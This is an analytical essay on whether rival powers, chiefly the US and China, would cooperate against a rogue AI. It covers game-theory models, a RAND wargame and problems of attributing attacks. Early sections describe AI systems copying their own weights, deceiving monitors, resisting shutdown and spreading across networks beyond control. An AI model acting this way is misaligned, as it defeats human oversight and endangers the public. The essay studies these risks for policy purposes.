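# Would rival great powers cooperate against a rogue AI?

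## What a shared AI threat is, and what cooperation would involve

A rogue AI is an AI system that has escaped human control and acts against human wishes. It could spread through computer networks in many countries at once, so it might threaten states that are otherwise enemies. Whether those states would cooperate depends on international relations as much as on technology. The United States and China are central to the question because their companies build most of the world's most capable AI and their governments distrust each other. AI did not reach the agenda of a meeting between their presidents until 2023.

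### Rogue AI and loss of control

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which a company sets by training the model on data. Anyone who has the file and enough specialised chips can run a copy. Companies increasingly run models as agents, which means they give the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and let it work through many steps without a person approving each one.

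A rogue AI acts against the wishes of its developer and of every government, and its developer cannot stop it. This becomes possible through loss of control, when the people responsible for a system can no longer correct it or shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, uses "loss of control" only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

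According to the same review, three conditions would have to be met together. The system must be able to undermine control, for instance by deceiving its monitors or copying itself to new machines. It must tend to use that ability, and somebody must have deployed it where it has the access to do harm. For example, an agent with broad rights on a company's servers might copy its own weights to an outside machine, steal computing time to run them, and make further copies before anyone noticed. Such a system need not be conscious or malicious. Training can leave a model with a goal its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, and the model may resist shutdown because being shut down would keep it from reaching that goal.

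Experts disagree about how likely this is. Experimenters have seen a model take what they presented as its own weights and copy them to new servers, but in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems could not bring about loss of control. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written by an international group of scientists, said that early signs pointed to highly autonomous, goal-directed systems as an imminent concern. It recommended continuous monitoring, in particular of models with strong hacking abilities. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but also recommended continued monitoring.

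Loss of control is also a broader idea than rogue AI. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates adversarial cases, where an AI works to defeat human control, from accidental ones, such as many automated systems reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. Disconnecting the systems ends that kind of accident. An adversarial AI is much harder for governments to handle because it adapts to whatever its opponents try.

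### An AI acting for no one, for terrorists or for a state

From the outside, a large cyberattack by a rogue AI could look just like one by a rival government or a criminal gang using a powerful model, but the right response depends on which it is.

A government that launched an attack can call it off, so the victim can threaten it, retaliate or bargain. Police can find terrorists and criminals, and companies can cut off their access to AI services. Washington and Beijing both have reason to help with this, since either could be attacked next. If an AI is acting for no one, there is nobody to arrest and perhaps nobody to bargain with. A RAND researcher told American lawmakers in 2025 that such a system might count as an independent actor in international affairs (The Washington Times, 2025). The remaining option is to find its copies and cut them off from the machines and networks they depend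 on, in every country where they run.

These responses conflict. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put American officials, former officials and analysts through a simulated attack of unknown origin. If China was behind it, the participants regarded it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and against a rogue AI they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could mobilise against China and collaborate closely with it at the same time. The exercise shows why the response depends so much on attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an attack and convincing others of it. All the players were on the American side, so the exercise doesn't show how Beijing would reason.

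People who start an attack can also lose control of it. Terrorists might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, which would then act outside their control. The Singapore scientists count this kind of deliberate release as loss of control. A state could also lose control of its own cyberweapon, and it would have strong reasons to keep that secret.

Misuse by terrorists and criminals is probably the easiest of these dangers for the two governments to discuss. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by members of an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue, explains that the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from third parties, so neither country has to hold back its own AI. A rogue AI is more awkward to discuss because it would most likely start out in a laboratory in one of the two countries.

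### Why the United States and China matter most

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 30. South Korea came next with 5, and Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. The count comes from a hand-picked list and includes models well short of the frontier, but the gap after second place is large. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*.

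Computing power is much less evenly spread. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research group that follows the industry, puts 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a smaller Chinese share by ownership, with Chinese companies holding just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which make up roughly a third of China's total by Epoch AI's median estimate.

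An escaped frontier model would probably be American or Chinese, and most of the chips able to run it are in the United States. The US government would have to do most of the work in any shutdown, and it would have to work through private owners, since five American companies hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power. China's importance comes more from the open-weight models its companies give away, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run a copy. No government can recall those copies once people around the world have downloaded them.

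That leaves a little under a fifth of the computing power for everyone else. Germany, Japan and France once led in supercomputing but had only marginal roles in AI computing by May 2025, according to figures from Epoch AI. Still, a rogue system could hide in even a small share of computing power, and Zheng argues that a deal between two countries encourages attackers to move to wherever the rules are weakest. Taiwan matters for manufacturing, because one company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

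Russia does not appear in Stanford's chart of selected model producers, but it is relevant as a nuclear power with skilled state hackers and as a partner whose views matter to China. Investigators of any major cyberattack would suspect those hackers early. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls from his time as US national security adviser that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China could not agree without publicly breaking with Russia.

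### What joint action could consist of

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses "cooperation" to cover both coordination, where parties pursue a common goal separately and in parallel, and collaboration, where they do the work jointly. Rivals can often coordinate when they can't collaborate. The forms of cooperation below run roughly from least to most demanding.

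Warning is the least demanding form of cooperation. One government tells the other that a dangerous system is loose, or that an attack that seems to come from its own territory actually comes from elsewhere. An incident channel is an agreed line for giving such warnings promptly in serious AI incidents. Kyle Chan, an American contributor to the Brookings essays, considers an attacker who disguises an attack on one country as the work of the other. A call could clear that up before anyone retaliates. Giving a warning would embarrass the government that gives it, and might expose a secret project.

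Governments would need to support their warnings with evidence to be believed. They could share records of what an AI did on their networks and, when the attackers are human, the prompts they used and the patterns in their behaviour. Sharing evidence is riskier than sharing a warning alone, because evidence tends to reveal how a government monitors its networks and where they are weak.

Sharing safety methods means passing on techniques that keep AI systems under control. According to Bucknall and colleagues, a government might fear that such cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, leak secrets or let the rival plant a hidden flaw. They judge the risks to be lower for common protocols and for research on verification (ways to check that the other side is doing what it promised) than for shared computing infrastructure and joint testing of models.

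A government that makes its own AI companies slow down or withhold a model gives up something central to the rivalry, and is worse off if the rival cheats. Sullivan points out that an algorithm's capabilities are far harder to establish than the number of missiles, which inspectors can count. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, nevertheless argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

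The most demanding form of cooperation is shutting down infected systems together. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, governments first contain the AI by cutting off data centres, networks and, in the extreme case, electricity. They then have to remove it before switching anything back on, because dormant copies could spread again. Each government would severely damage its own economy while relying on the others to do the same, and one large country that refused could undo the effort. Gruetzemacher thinks that once an AI has established itself worldwide, states can deal with it only if they coordinate or if some of them violate the sovereignty of others.

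The order is not strict, since a government might find it easier to switch off a few data centres than to admit that its own military laboratory had lost control of a model.

### Before a crisis and during one

Most of these forms of cooperation can happen before or during an emergency, but the obstacles differ. Beforehand, the rival powers have time to negotiate, but the threat is hypothetical and they are already racing to build better AI. During an attack, the danger is obvious, but they may not know its source, and their phone lines may be unsafe.

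Rivals have reason to prepare before a crisis, because agreements can take a long time to negotiate and an AI threat could spread quickly. According to Sullivan, the joint statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, although hardly anyone disagreed with its content. In the RAND scenario, people discover only a week after the first attack that AI agents have spread through systems worldwide. Participants thought that an effective response at that stage might be nearly impossible without earlier preparation. Smith and colleagues, however, expect that American policy will in practice develop through crises, because the effects of advanced AI are so uncertain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes loss of control as more likely to emerge gradually than all at once, which would give rivals a period of small incidents in which they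 could practise cooperating.

Rivals could agree early on what counts as an emergency. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions of loss of control and found no agreed definition. A bill in the US Senate would count any system that departs from its operators' rules, while the strictest category that Stix and colleagues describe is human extinction. A government that used the Senate bill's wording would raise the alarm constantly, and waiting for the strictest category would mean acting too late.

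### Two opposed expectations

On one view, a threat to everyone's survival overrides rivalry. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, and that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. Cold War history supports this view. Bucknall and colleagues mention that the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, and that the two later worked together on ways to verify arms agreements. Cooperating against a rogue AI might even be easier than cooperating on nuclear weapons, since the AI belongs to neither side and containing it need not weaken either against the other. Yang draws a similar contrast with weapons in the title of *US, China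 should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026), published two days after a Trump–Xi summit in Washington.

The opposing view is that suspicion, doubt about the source of an attack and the race for advantage would delay action until it was too late. Several statements in September 2026 supported this view. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for cooperation with China to slow AI development, but also urging the United States to keep advanced chips from China. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by referring to "fearmongering", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) recounts. President Trump kept repeating that the country which leads in AI wins. The two countries also may not see the same danger. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, questioned whether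 Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American firms were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports the remark, but also finds that a run of incidents in the United States has made it harder for China to dismiss the worry as an American obsession.

Greminger's argument depends on both governments perceiving the same threat, and the pessimists doubt that would happen in time. They can grant that two governments certain of facing a rogue AI would help each other, but they think the governments would spend the decisive days uncertain, each with some reason to suspect the other. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, asks for less than either camp has in mind. Sacks told the Associated Press that a formal agreement may be near impossible, and that it would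 be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

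## How the size of a threat changes what rivals do

People who expect a shared danger to override rivalry usually have a very large danger in mind. Scholars of international relations have tried to work out how large it must be, and what can stop rivals from cooperating even then. These scholars were thinking of threats from other states, and most wrote during the Cold War, so their theories need some adjusting to fit a rogue AI.

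### Choosing the greater danger

Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, argued in the 1980s that states band together against whichever state is most threatening. An older view is that they band together against whichever is strongest. Walt counted power as one part of a threat, along with how close a state is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. In a study of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, he found that this "balance of threat" explained their alliances better than power alone did. It also helps explain why the United States and Britain allied with the Soviet Union against Germany.

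A capable rogue AI would rank high on some of these measures. It could attack over the internet, so distance would protect nobody. But balance-of-threat theory predicts that rivals will join forces when each sees the AI as clearly more dangerous than the other rival. A system hiding on a few hundred stolen servers probably wouldn't frighten American officials more than China does, and by the time it did, containing it might be much harder.

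Walt's theory is about which side a state joins. Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, asked in a 1978 article why states often fail to cooperate even when they would all gain from it. The article's central idea is the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe, even if nobody intends to attack. The others arm in response, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

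Both conditions might hold for AI. A model that finds flaws in a country's own networks for engineers to repair can find the same flaws in a rival's. If the United States built a force of AI agents to hunt down rogue systems, Beijing could easily see it as preparation for cyberwar. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a similar spiral in the competition to build advanced AI. They think it is not obvious that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but warn that China may feel compelled to start if Americans keep describing the competition as a race.

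Jervis also identified five changes that make cooperation more likely: greater gains from acting together, smaller losses for a state that cooperates when the other doesn't, smaller gains from taking advantage of the other side, greater harm from joint failure, and better reason to expect the other's cooperation. A larger threat increases the harm from joint failure and the gains from preventing it, but has much less effect on the other three. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as a case of rivals reducing uncertainty. It gave members better reason to expect each other's cooperation by letting them fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, using sensors that all of them had agreed on. The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty.

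### When both gain but one gains more

Even if neither of two governments expected the other to cheat, one might reject a bargain because its partner would gain more and could later use that advantage against it. Scholars call this the problem of relative gains. Joseph Grieco made this argument in 1988 in reply to Robert Keohane, whose *After Hegemony* (1984) became a standard account of cooperation between states. Keohane thought that governments care mostly about their own gains and miss good bargains largely because they fear cheating. International institutions can ease that fear by supplying information and making cheating less attractive.

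Grieco expressed the value a state places on cooperation as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI safety agreement is worth 10 to the United States and 15 to China. If k is 0, the United States values the agreement at 10. If k is 1, it values the agreement at 5. If k is more than 2, it refuses, even though both countries would gain and neither would cheat.

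Robert Powell argued in 1991 that a state worries about a rival gaining more than it does when the rival could use the difference to attack successfully with bearable losses. Where war would ruin both sides, they have less reason to worry. Keohane later accepted that relative gains matter under some conditions, which narrowed the dispute to what those conditions are.

The conditions are mixed for the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, so war would be ruinous and k should be low. However, Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry advanced AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either would weaken the rival's nuclear deterrent. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts. But if leaders share the analysts' worry, they may treat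 even a small lead in AI as a matter of survival.

Commentators disagree about how competition between the United States and China affects their willingness to cooperate on AI. An article in China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based online magazine, observes that the two countries share many worries about AI, including loss of control in military systems, but judge each proposal first by whether it helps the other side. The country in front has the most reason to judge proposals this way, since joint work could help the other catch up. A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that a close race is the best time for a truce, because both powers would then get transformative AI at about the same time and the balance between them would survive. That argument is stronger for models, where the American lead is small, than for computing power, where it is very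 large.

### A worked example

In a simple example that combines these ideas, two states face a rogue AI, and each can either act against it, perhaps by shutting down infected data centres, or hold back. The numbers are illustrative and the units arbitrary.

Let L be what each state loses if nobody contains the AI. Containment fails with probability 0.2 if both states act, 0.7 if only one does and 0.9 if neither does. A state loses 10 by acting. If it acts alone, it loses another 20 and its rival gains 20, perhaps because its companies are offline while the rival's keep running. The table gives one state's expected loss in each case.

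| What the two states do | Expected loss | L = 30 | L = 100 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both act | 0.2L + 10 | 16 | 30 | 50 |
| It acts alone | 0.7L + 30 | 51 | 100 | 170 |
| It holds back while the rival acts | 0.7L − 20 | 1 | 50 | 120 |
| Neither acts | 0.9L | 27 | 90 | 180 |

Leaving aside its effect on the risk from the AI, acting always leaves a state 30 worse off than holding back. The state loses 10 by acting, and it also either loses 20 to a rival that holds back or gives up the 20 it could have taken from a rival that acts. If the rival acts, joining in cuts the chance of failure from 0.7 to 0.2, which is worth 0.5L, so the state does better by acting when L is above 60. If the rival holds back, acting cuts the chance of failure only from 0.9 to 0.7, which is worth 0.2L, so L must be above 150. Both states prefer joint action to joint inaction when L is above about 14, because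 0.2L + 10 is then less than 0.9L.

When the threat is below 14, fighting the AI isn't worthwhile even if both states take part. From about 14 to 60, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by holding back no matter what the other does, though both would gain if both acted. From 60 to 150, they are in an assurance game, where each does best by doing what the other does. Above 150, each does better by acting no matter what the other does.

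The assurance game is also known as the stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that AI competition between countries looks more like a stag hunt than a race. It suggests that part of what the United States and China could gain by cooperating is avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating the threat from each other and escalating in response.

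In this range, much depends on what each government expects the other to do. Suppose L = 100 and the rival will act with probability p. The expected loss is 30p + 100(1 − p) from acting and 50p + 90(1 − p) from holding back, so acting is better when p is above one third. Across the whole range, the state should act if p is greater than 100/L − 2/3, which means it needs to be about 58% confident that the rival will act at L = 80 but only 17% confident at L = 120. A bigger threat therefore reduces the trust that cooperation requires, even when it is well below the size at which no trust is needed.

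Rivalry raises these thresholds considerably. Without the 20 that passes between the states, a state would lose just 10 by acting. The assurance game would then begin at L = 20, and above 50 each state would act whatever the other did. If 40 passed between them, the assurance game would begin at 100, and a state would act alone only above 250. This is the dispute over relative gains in another form, because the same AI can be dangerous enough to unite two mildly competitive states but not two bitter rivals.

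The example also assumes that the second state to act reduces the chance of failure more than the first. That is plausible if the AI can shelter in any large country that refuses to help. If instead the first state could cut the chance of failure from 0.9 to 0.4 by itself, and the second only from 0.4 to 0.2, then each would want the other to act when the size of the threat was between 60 and 150. China might want the United States to deal with an outbreak mostly on American machines.

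### Disagreement, exposure and the hope of owning the AI

So far both states have agreed on L. Suppose instead that one government puts it at 200 and the other at 40. The first acts, the second holds back and benefits, and containment probably fails. Even if both privately put it at 100, each might hold back because it believes the other takes the danger less seriously. Each needs to know that the other agrees, which is harder when people like Eric Xu publicly doubt whether Chinese AI faces these risks yet.

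Agreement may be hardest to reach before anything has gone wrong. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligent AI to dismiss it as science fiction. They note that this complacency may have one benefit, since a government that doesn't believe in the danger has less reason to start a preventive war over it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, divides the US–Chinese competition into four phases, from both countries pursuing human-level AI to both having it, each with different choices and risks. CNAS adds that the phases could blur together if such AI arrives gradually or is hard to observe. Two governments could then disagree about L because they disagree about whether human-level AI already exists.

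The danger would also be unequal. A country that can disconnect its networks from the rest of the world might expect to lose less than one whose banks and hospitals depend on foreign data centres. States would also give up different amounts by acting, and the United States, which has most of the AI chips, would have far more to switch off. If L is 200 for one state and 50 for the other, only one of them acts, just as when they disagree. The more exposed state could pay the other to help, but it would have to admit how vulnerable it was.

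A government might also hope to capture the AI, or learn enough from it to build its own. If that hope is worth 30 to any state that holds back, a state that acts now gives up 60 instead of 30, and the assurance game does not begin until L reaches 120. At L = 100 the two states are back in a prisoner's dilemma, although the AI is as dangerous as before. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which players who thought that human-level AI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. They were responding to a rival's programme, not an escaped system, but a government that saw an escaped system as a prize might well reason the same way.

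All of this takes for granted that both states know an AI is attacking them, which they may doubt.

### Racing before anything escapes

The size of the threat also affects how carefully the two countries build AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled that choice for RAND in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace people in most or all economically and militarily important tasks. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country’s chance of being first is x, which is below one half. If either speeds up, each country loses c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

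A country that speeds up while its rival doesn't gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. With illustrative values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.25 for x, the gain is 20. If c is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both speed up. If c is above 20, neither wants to speed up first, but each will speed up if it expects the other to.

In this model, unlike the containment example, no danger is large enough to make it worthwhile for one country to hold back alone. Once one speeds up, both suffer the full harm c, so the other loses nothing more by racing too. This follows from the assumption that two reckless programmes are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues suggest changing. With the same numbers, if the second programme added more than 20 to the expected harm, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

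Martin and Kelly's conclusion that mutual restraint is rational is therefore easier to defend when both governments think the risk exceeds the prize and each expects the other to hold back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, agrees that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman thinks this doesn't require trust, because the two countries could agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes. Abraham and colleagues likewise put their hopes in verification.

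They also consider a longer contest in which the countries choose their pace repeatedly. Either can then punish the other for speeding up by speeding up too, if it can detect the change. This works best when AGI seems far away and steady progress at the baseline pace brings greater benefits than a race. As AGI seems closer, the prize for being first matters more relative to those steady gains. If leaders think the prize outweighs the danger, restraint gets harder as the systems become more powerful.

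But risks can also accumulate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends another model of the race to include growing risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation to limit that spread.

The results of formal models depend on assumed payoffs, which nobody can measure. RAND researchers also studied more broadly how AGI would change the incentives for conflict, competition and cooperation between the United States and China. They concluded in 2025 that its arrival could increase the risk of war but also give both governments reasons to reduce that risk, and that at least some cooperation would probably leave both better off. They didn't expect cooperation without deliberate diplomacy, which they recommended starting right away. Their advice fits an assurance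 game, in which both sides do best by cooperating but each needs a reason to expect that the other will.

### Whether common threats unite people

Leaders and voters act on feelings as well as calculation, and a common threat might also change how rivals feel about each other. The best-known evidence for this comes from a 1954 summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, where the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and colleagues divided 22 boys, most of them 11 years old, into two groups. They kept the groups apart for about a week and then had them compete for prizes. The groups insulted each other, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

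Shared meals and films didn't help, so the staff arranged problems that neither group could easily solve alone. They cut off the camp's water and blamed vandals, and later pretended that a truck needed to fetch food would not start. The boys worked together. After the first task they soon went back to trading insults, but over several tasks the hostility faded. If governments are at all similar, one shared emergency might do little for relations between them, and a series of smaller ones might do more.

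Sherif had avoided giving the boys a common enemy. In an earlier camp, a contest against an outside team had united rival groups for a while, but Sherif thought this merely shifted the conflict to larger groups. That objection matters less with a rogue AI, since the larger conflict would be between people and a machine.

Critics question how much of the boys' behaviour came from the situation rather than the staff. Gina Perry, who went through Sherif's papers and interviewed former participants for *The Lost Boys* (2018), found that the researchers had encouraged the hostility. She also described a 1953 camp where the boys made friends before the researchers divided them. These boys wouldn't turn on each other and grew suspicious of the staff, and Sherif ended the experiment early. The psychologist Michael Billig had already argued in the 1970s that the staff were a third group with power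 over the other two. The United States and China have nobody above them to choose a problem they can solve and make sure that both see it. The comparison is also limited because no boy at the camp stood to gain from the water shortage.

Research on American politics gives less reason to expect unity. In 2021, the political scientist Rachel Myrick used congressional speeches, opinion polls and an experiment to test politicians' frequent claim that a foreign enemy brings the country's parties together. Across 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president narrowed slightly during security crises. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, about half of that effect had gone and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. Elections and divisions in Congress explained far more of the gap. Speeches in Congress about a hostile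 country did not consistently become less partisan during a crisis.

In the experiment, a 2019 survey of 2,500 American adults, most participants read a report on the threat from China. When the report came from nonpartisan experts, the gap between the parties' views of the threat was about a third as large as among people who read nothing. When the same report came from the Trump administration, the gap was twice as large as among people who read nothing. *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?* revisited the question and found no measurable change in how much partisans disliked each other.

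These studies are about parties in one country, and the threat in the experiment was China, so they don't show how the United States and China would treat each other when facing a rogue AI. They do bear on whether an American president could win support at home for working with China. Americans might believe a warning from independent scientists but divide along party lines if the same warning came from the White House. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick 2026) discusses Myrick's 2025 book on the opposite effect, how domestic polarization affects foreign policy.

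During the Geneva summit of November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev took a private walk with only their interpreters. Gorbachev recalled in 2009 that Reagan asked him whether the Soviet Union would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. Gorbachev said it would, and Reagan promised the same in return. Reagan told a school audience a version of the story a few weeks after the summit.

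Each man could promise help easily because an alien attack would raise few of the doubts that arise in the worked example. The danger would be plain to both countries, and neither would have built the attackers or have much hope of owning them. The promise also required nothing of either man at the time. Gorbachev mentioned the conversation in a 1987 speech in Moscow. He did not dispute Reagan's idea, but thought it was too early to worry about such an invasion.

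## Finding out who or what is behind an attack

Reagan and Gorbachev imagined an enemy that neither could mistake for the other. Victims of cyberattacks can seldom be so sure who attacked them. Attackers usually work through other people's computers, often in several countries, so investigators have to infer who was responsible from the code the attackers used, the machines they passed through and what they took. Governments also draw on spies and intercepted messages, but they rarely show that evidence to anyone else.

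Investigators have more to find out when an attacker may have used an AI agent. They need to know whether a person or an AI chose the steps, which model was involved, who was running it, and whether that operator intended the attack. A government might establish everything except the operator's intent and still not know whether another state had attacked it.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is the most detailed attempt so far to see how officials would cope with an attack of unknown origin. Smith and colleagues ran the game four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time, and published the results that October. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each game took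 two hours and needed no preparation. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, but all the players in the fourth game were officials.

In the first turn, a cyberattack strikes driverless cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. American intelligence cannot identify who is responsible, but the players must still advise the president. In the second turn, a week later, intelligence confirms that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

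The players' advice depended on whom they blamed, and they saw confronting China and working with it as incompatible. Smith and colleagues found that uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures.

Players remained suspicious of China even once they were certain what was behind the attack. In the second turn, all four groups said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and they wished somebody had set up a back channel to Beijing beforehand. But players also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis while the United States was busy with it.

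The players called some steps "no-regret" options because they made sense whoever was responsible. These were to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles. But China might see an American rush to protect military command systems as preparation for war, so a government taking these steps would be wise to explain why.

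Players wanted a team that could quickly establish where an AI agent came from, who owned it, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. They noted that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. In the American case, the investigators might therefore need help from the company whose model they were investigating.

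The game had no Chinese team, so nobody could misread American moves, refuse to help or offer help that the Americans distrusted. The players also never had to decide when the evidence against a rogue AI was strong enough, because the organisers gave them the answer between turns. A real government would more likely go from 20% sure that a rogue AI was responsible to 50% to 70%, with some officials at each stage insisting that China was behind the attack.

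### How sure a government would have to be

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much evidence such a government would need. The government can take joint action, which means opening its networks and sharing what it knows with the rival, or confront the rival and defend itself. The table gives its loss in each case.

| | A rogue AI did it | The rival did it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint action | 30 | 120 |
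| Confrontation | 90 | 40 |

The worst mistake is opening up to the attacker. Confronting an innocent rival while an AI spreads is not much better.

If p is the probability that a rogue AI carried out the attack, the expected loss is 30p + 120(1 − p) from joint action and 90p + 40(1 − p) from confrontation. Joint action has the lower expected loss only when p is above 4/7, or about 0.57. A government that thought the two explanations equally likely would therefore do better to confront its rival.

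Suppose the government initially puts the probability of a rogue AI at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, which seems reasonable for a kind of attacker that no state has fought before. Investigators then find two independent clues, for instance that the attack damaged the rival's own networks just as badly and that the attacker ignored secrets any spy would have taken. If each clue is three times as likely under a rogue AI as under an attack by the rival, each multiplies the odds by 3. One clue raises the probability to 0.43, and both raise it to 0.69. At 0.69, the expected loss is about 58 from joint action and about 75 from confrontation, so the government should cooperate.

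Clues are weaker evidence of a rogue AI if the rival could have faked them, even when the rival is innocent and faked nothing. A factor of 3 could mean that a clue turns up in 90% of attacks by a rogue AI and 30% of attacks by the rival. If the rival could raise its own figure to 60% by planting the clue to hide its involvement, the factor falls to 1.5. Two such clues bring the probability to 0.36, well short of the threshold, and the government would need five to pass it.

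Even 0.36 may be too high, because it is correct only if the clues are independent. A forger who thought of planting one would probably think of planting the other. If the second clue added no information, the probability would be 0.27.

Better evidence is one way to reduce the expected loss. At the threshold of 0.57, the government's expected loss is about 69 whichever option it picks, and knowing the truth would cut that to 34. At 0.2, knowing the truth would cut the loss only from 50 to 38. Governments therefore gain most from waiting for investigators when they are least sure which option to pick, but if a rogue AI is responsible, it spreads while they wait.

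A government could also cooperate only partly, for example by sending the rival a list of infected machines without giving it access to its own networks. If that lowered the loss from trusting a guilty rival from 120 to 70 and worked just as well against a rogue AI, the threshold would fall to one third, and the government's estimate of 0.36 would be enough. Limited help would probably work somewhat less well against a rogue AI, though. If the loss in that case were 40 instead of 30, the threshold would be 0.375, and 0.36 would fall just short.

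### The false trail of Olympic Destroyer

Attackers do plant false clues. On 9 February 2018, malicious software that security researchers named Olympic Destroyer attacked the Winter Olympics organisers' computers as the opening ceremony began in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It disrupted wireless internet at the stadium and took down the Games' website, so some spectators could not print their tickets.

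Analysts soon found code that resembled the work of North Korean hackers, and some found similarities to Chinese groups. In March, researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, showed that somebody had forged part of the program. A hidden record of the tools used to build it matched a known North Korean program exactly but didn't fit the rest of the file. By then the Washington Post had reported that American intelligence officials blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia, whose athletes could compete only as neutrals after a doping scandal, denied involvement. The American and British governments did not formally accuse Russian military intelligence of the attack until October 2020, when American prosecutors charged six of its officers.

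The false trail was exposed within weeks, which is encouraging, but the forger had overlooked a detail that a more careful forger, or a capable AI, might have caught. The case also shows that officials can reach a conclusion long before they make a public case for it. American officials seem to have decided in about two weeks, whereas the public case took more than two and a half years. A rival government asked to join an emergency operation would have to rely on whatever evidence the Americans were willing to share.

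### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026

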